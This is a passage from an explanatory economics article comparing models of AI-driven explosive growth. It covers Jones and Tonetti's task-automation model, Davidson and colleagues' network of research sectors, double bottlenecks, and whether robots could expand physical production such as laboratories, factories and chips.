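
A third suggestion is to add digital workers, which companies could create much faster than a population grows. Jones and Tonetti's model can already include them, as machines that can do many tasks at once. The pace of automation would change, though, because companies could give the same AI one task after another instead of inventing a new machine for each. Past data would be a poor guide to how long that takes.

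AI may also help people with the tasks they keep. A nurse with a good AI assistant might look after more patients, even if no machine can replace the nurse. Jones and Tonetti chose their rate of human improvement, 0.5% a year, by introspection. If AI raised this rate to 3%, growth would eventually settle at 3% even in an economy where people always kept some tasks.

The blogger Bayesian Investor objects to the timing, expecting robots to do general physical work as well as a typical person by around 2030 and growth to reach at least 30% a year by 2040. From then on, σ between human tasks would hardly matter, because the remaining weak links, such as energy, would no longer involve human labour. The formula for the rising ceiling implies that 30% growth at σ = 0.3 requires the tasks left to people to halve about every four years instead of every 40.

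The evidence for such a change is mostly the rapid growth in the length of computer tasks that AI can complete. Bayesian Investor claims that this trend will carry over to physical work but doesn't establish that it will. Bayesian Investor is right, however, that Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from recent AI.

### Research fields that feed one another

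Coey's remaining objection is that the model has only one stock of ideas, so AI research can't speed itself up separately from everything else. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models research as a network of sectors. Progress in one sector makes research in others more productive, as when better chips let software researchers run more AI.

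Automation strengthens two feedback loops in this network. In the technological loop, better software and chips supply more AI researchers, which improve software and chips further. In the economic loop, higher output pays for more research. Growth explodes if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

An example with only two sectors, much simpler than the full network, shows why a little automation in the second sector can matter. Suppose AI does all software research and a share f of chip research, while the numbers of chips and human researchers stay fixed. Let r again be the return to research, the number of times a technology doubles when the total research behind it doubles. If σ between research tasks is 1, progress accelerates when

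r(software) + f × r(chips) > 1.

With a software return of 0.8, the software loop would fade on its own. Bloom and colleagues' β of 0.2, based on the history of Moore's law, implies a return of about 5 for chips. If AI does 5% of chip research, that adds 0.25 (5% of 5), which brings the sum above 1, to 1.05, and progress accelerates. The economic loop would add another 0.05 if 10% more AI labour raised output by 0.5% and companies bought 0.5% more chips as a result.

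Better chips can run more experiments as well as more AI researchers, so they also ease the shortage of computing power for experiments. With Ho and Whitfill's central estimate for language models and a weight of two thirds on computing, the software loop alone had an effective return of 0.63, well below the threshold. If chips improve too, AI has to do only a little over 3% of chip research for progress to accelerate, or about 6% with the estimate for computer vision.

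Davidson and colleagues ran a simulation based on trends in AI progress. If AI does all software research and 5% of research in other sectors, their model reaches a singularity, where output becomes infinite, within six years.

The six years begin only once AI does all software research, and Owen and Bye concluded for Epoch AI in October 2026 that it could not yet do so. The two-sector formula also has no delays and assumes that all the additional AI researchers can usefully work at once. A new chip plant takes three to five years to reach full output, so the chip half of the loop could hardly repeat more than once or twice in six years. A six-year explosion would therefore have to come mostly from software running on chips from existing plants.

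### What happens to the loop if tasks are complements

The 5% keeps its importance only if σ is 1. At σ = 0.5, even unlimited AI labour on 5% of chip research speeds up that research by at most 11%, assuming the people AI replaces move to the other tasks. Once chip research reaches that limit, the chip sector adds nothing more to the loop until AI takes over more tasks.

Davidson and colleagues conclude that bottlenecks don't overturn their result if automation advances fast enough. Under the formula for the rising ceiling, once AI labour is unlimited, research doubles in speed each time the share of tasks left to people falls by 29% at σ = 0.5, or by 38% at σ = 0.3. For the acceleration to continue, each such fall has to take less time than the last.

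| | Jones and Tonetti | Davidson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| How technology improves | One stock of ideas improves machines at every task | Research sectors improve one another |
| What AI takes over | Tasks across the whole economy, at a pace taken from the past | All software research, and 5% of research elsewhere |
| Role of bottlenecks | Central, with σ at 0.3 | Harmless if automation advances fast enough |
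| Explosion | Before 2060 in the fast case | Within six years of full automation of software research |

The two models agree more than their headline results suggest. In both, strong bottlenecks delay explosive growth but prevent it only if automation is too slow or incomplete. The models differ most in their starting points. Davidson and colleagues start after AI has taken over an entire field of research, whereas Jones and Tonetti's economy automates its tasks gradually, including many that have nothing to do with computers.

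For the next decade or two, evidence about the pace of automation would do more to settle the dispute than a better estimate of σ. An economist could follow a fixed list of tasks, in research and elsewhere, and record each year how many still need a person. If the number fell by a few percent a year, the slow forecasts would look right. If it halved within four or five years and kept halving, they would look badly wrong, even if σ were 0.3.

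### Bottlenecks inside bottlenecks

Slow tasks hold back progress within each research field. Even if research progress became explosive, sectors that improve slowly would still hold back the economy as a whole. Benjamin Jones calls this combination "double bottlenecks."

Suppose half of the economy depends on technologies that AI can improve entirely on a computer, and the other half on technologies that need long physical trials. Over twenty years, the first half becomes 1,000 times as productive, while the second becomes 1.5 times as productive, the result of ordinary growth of 2% a year. If the two halves started with equal weight and people and machines did not move between them, total output would be 3 times as high at σ = 0.5 and twice as high at σ = 0.3.

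Doubling in twenty years is growth of 3.5% a year, which is clearly faster than 2% but far from explosive. If the first half became a million times more productive, output would barely rise further. A much smaller improvement in the second half, the physical trials, would double total output again if it made them 3 times as productive instead of 1.5 times.

Because the bottlenecks are nested, a breakthrough that speeds up physical trials also speeds up research in the sectors that were holding back the economy. It therefore matters a lot whether AI can expand the supply of laboratories, factories and physical labor.

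### Can robots build more of what is scarce?

A scarce input puts a ceiling on progress only if it stays fixed or grows slowly. If robots could do all the physical work of building laboratories, factories and more robots, that condition would no longer hold.

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* describes three stages in which AI might speed up physical production. At first AI would direct human workers, which Forethought thinks could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Fully automated factories would come next, and with current physical technology they could build copies of themselves about once a year. Much later, machines on the scale of living cells might copy themselves within days or weeks.

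Doubling every year would remove most of the limits on research described so far. With ρ at −0.4, the physical inputs to research would have to grow about thirtyfold for a century of progress to fit into a decade. Annual doubling would increase them about a thousandfold over that decade, and doubling every two years would give the required thirtyfold.

An industrial explosion would require each dollar of capital to produce much more, as well as robots to replace workers. In Jones and Tonetti's model, machines, buildings and other capital are worth 2.5 years of output. Investing a fifth of output adds 8% to this stock each year, and 5% of it wears out, so it grows by 3% a year. If robots replaced every worker tomorrow but a dollar of capital produced no more than it does now, the economy would still grow by only 3% a year. For the economy to double every year, each dollar of capital would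 have to produce about 13 times as much, or 2.6 times as much if all output were reinvested.

A group of factories that made only robots and more factories could do better than this average, because it wouldn't need the houses and roads that make up much of today's capital. But it would have to make, or be able to buy, all its parts. If robots built everything except their chips, the supply of chips would limit their growth. If that supply grew by 30% a year, as ASML plans for its output of lithography machines, the number of robots could double only every 2.6 years.

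How long physical bottlenecks last also depends on how many robots there are at the start. A million capable robots that doubled in number every year would become about a billion after ten years. For most of that decade, people would still do most of the physical work.

Nobody knows when the first million general-purpose robots will exist. Bayesian Investor thinks that software is no longer the main obstacle and that ordinary hardware engineering will solve the remaining problems. The Samsung engineer doubted that capable humanoid robots would arrive within ten years. Charles Jones cites self-driving cars as a warning about slow progress, because more than 20 years have passed since DARPA, a US military research agency, held its 2005 race for driverless vehicles. A car that drives well most of the time still needs years of work on rare situations, and a general-purpose robot would face far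 more kinds of them.

Natural resources could also run short. In Conversable Economist, Taylor notes that AI won't create more land or raw materials, and Bayesian Investor expects energy to limit growth after 2030. These limits are real but probably distant for research, which uses a small part of the world's land and energy. A robot economy that had to power a thousand times as many factories would reach them much sooner than one that only had to build more laboratories.

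More equipment helps least when the bottleneck is time. Robots could build enough clinics and animal facilities to run a hundred times as many drug trials at once, but a year-long trial would still take a year.
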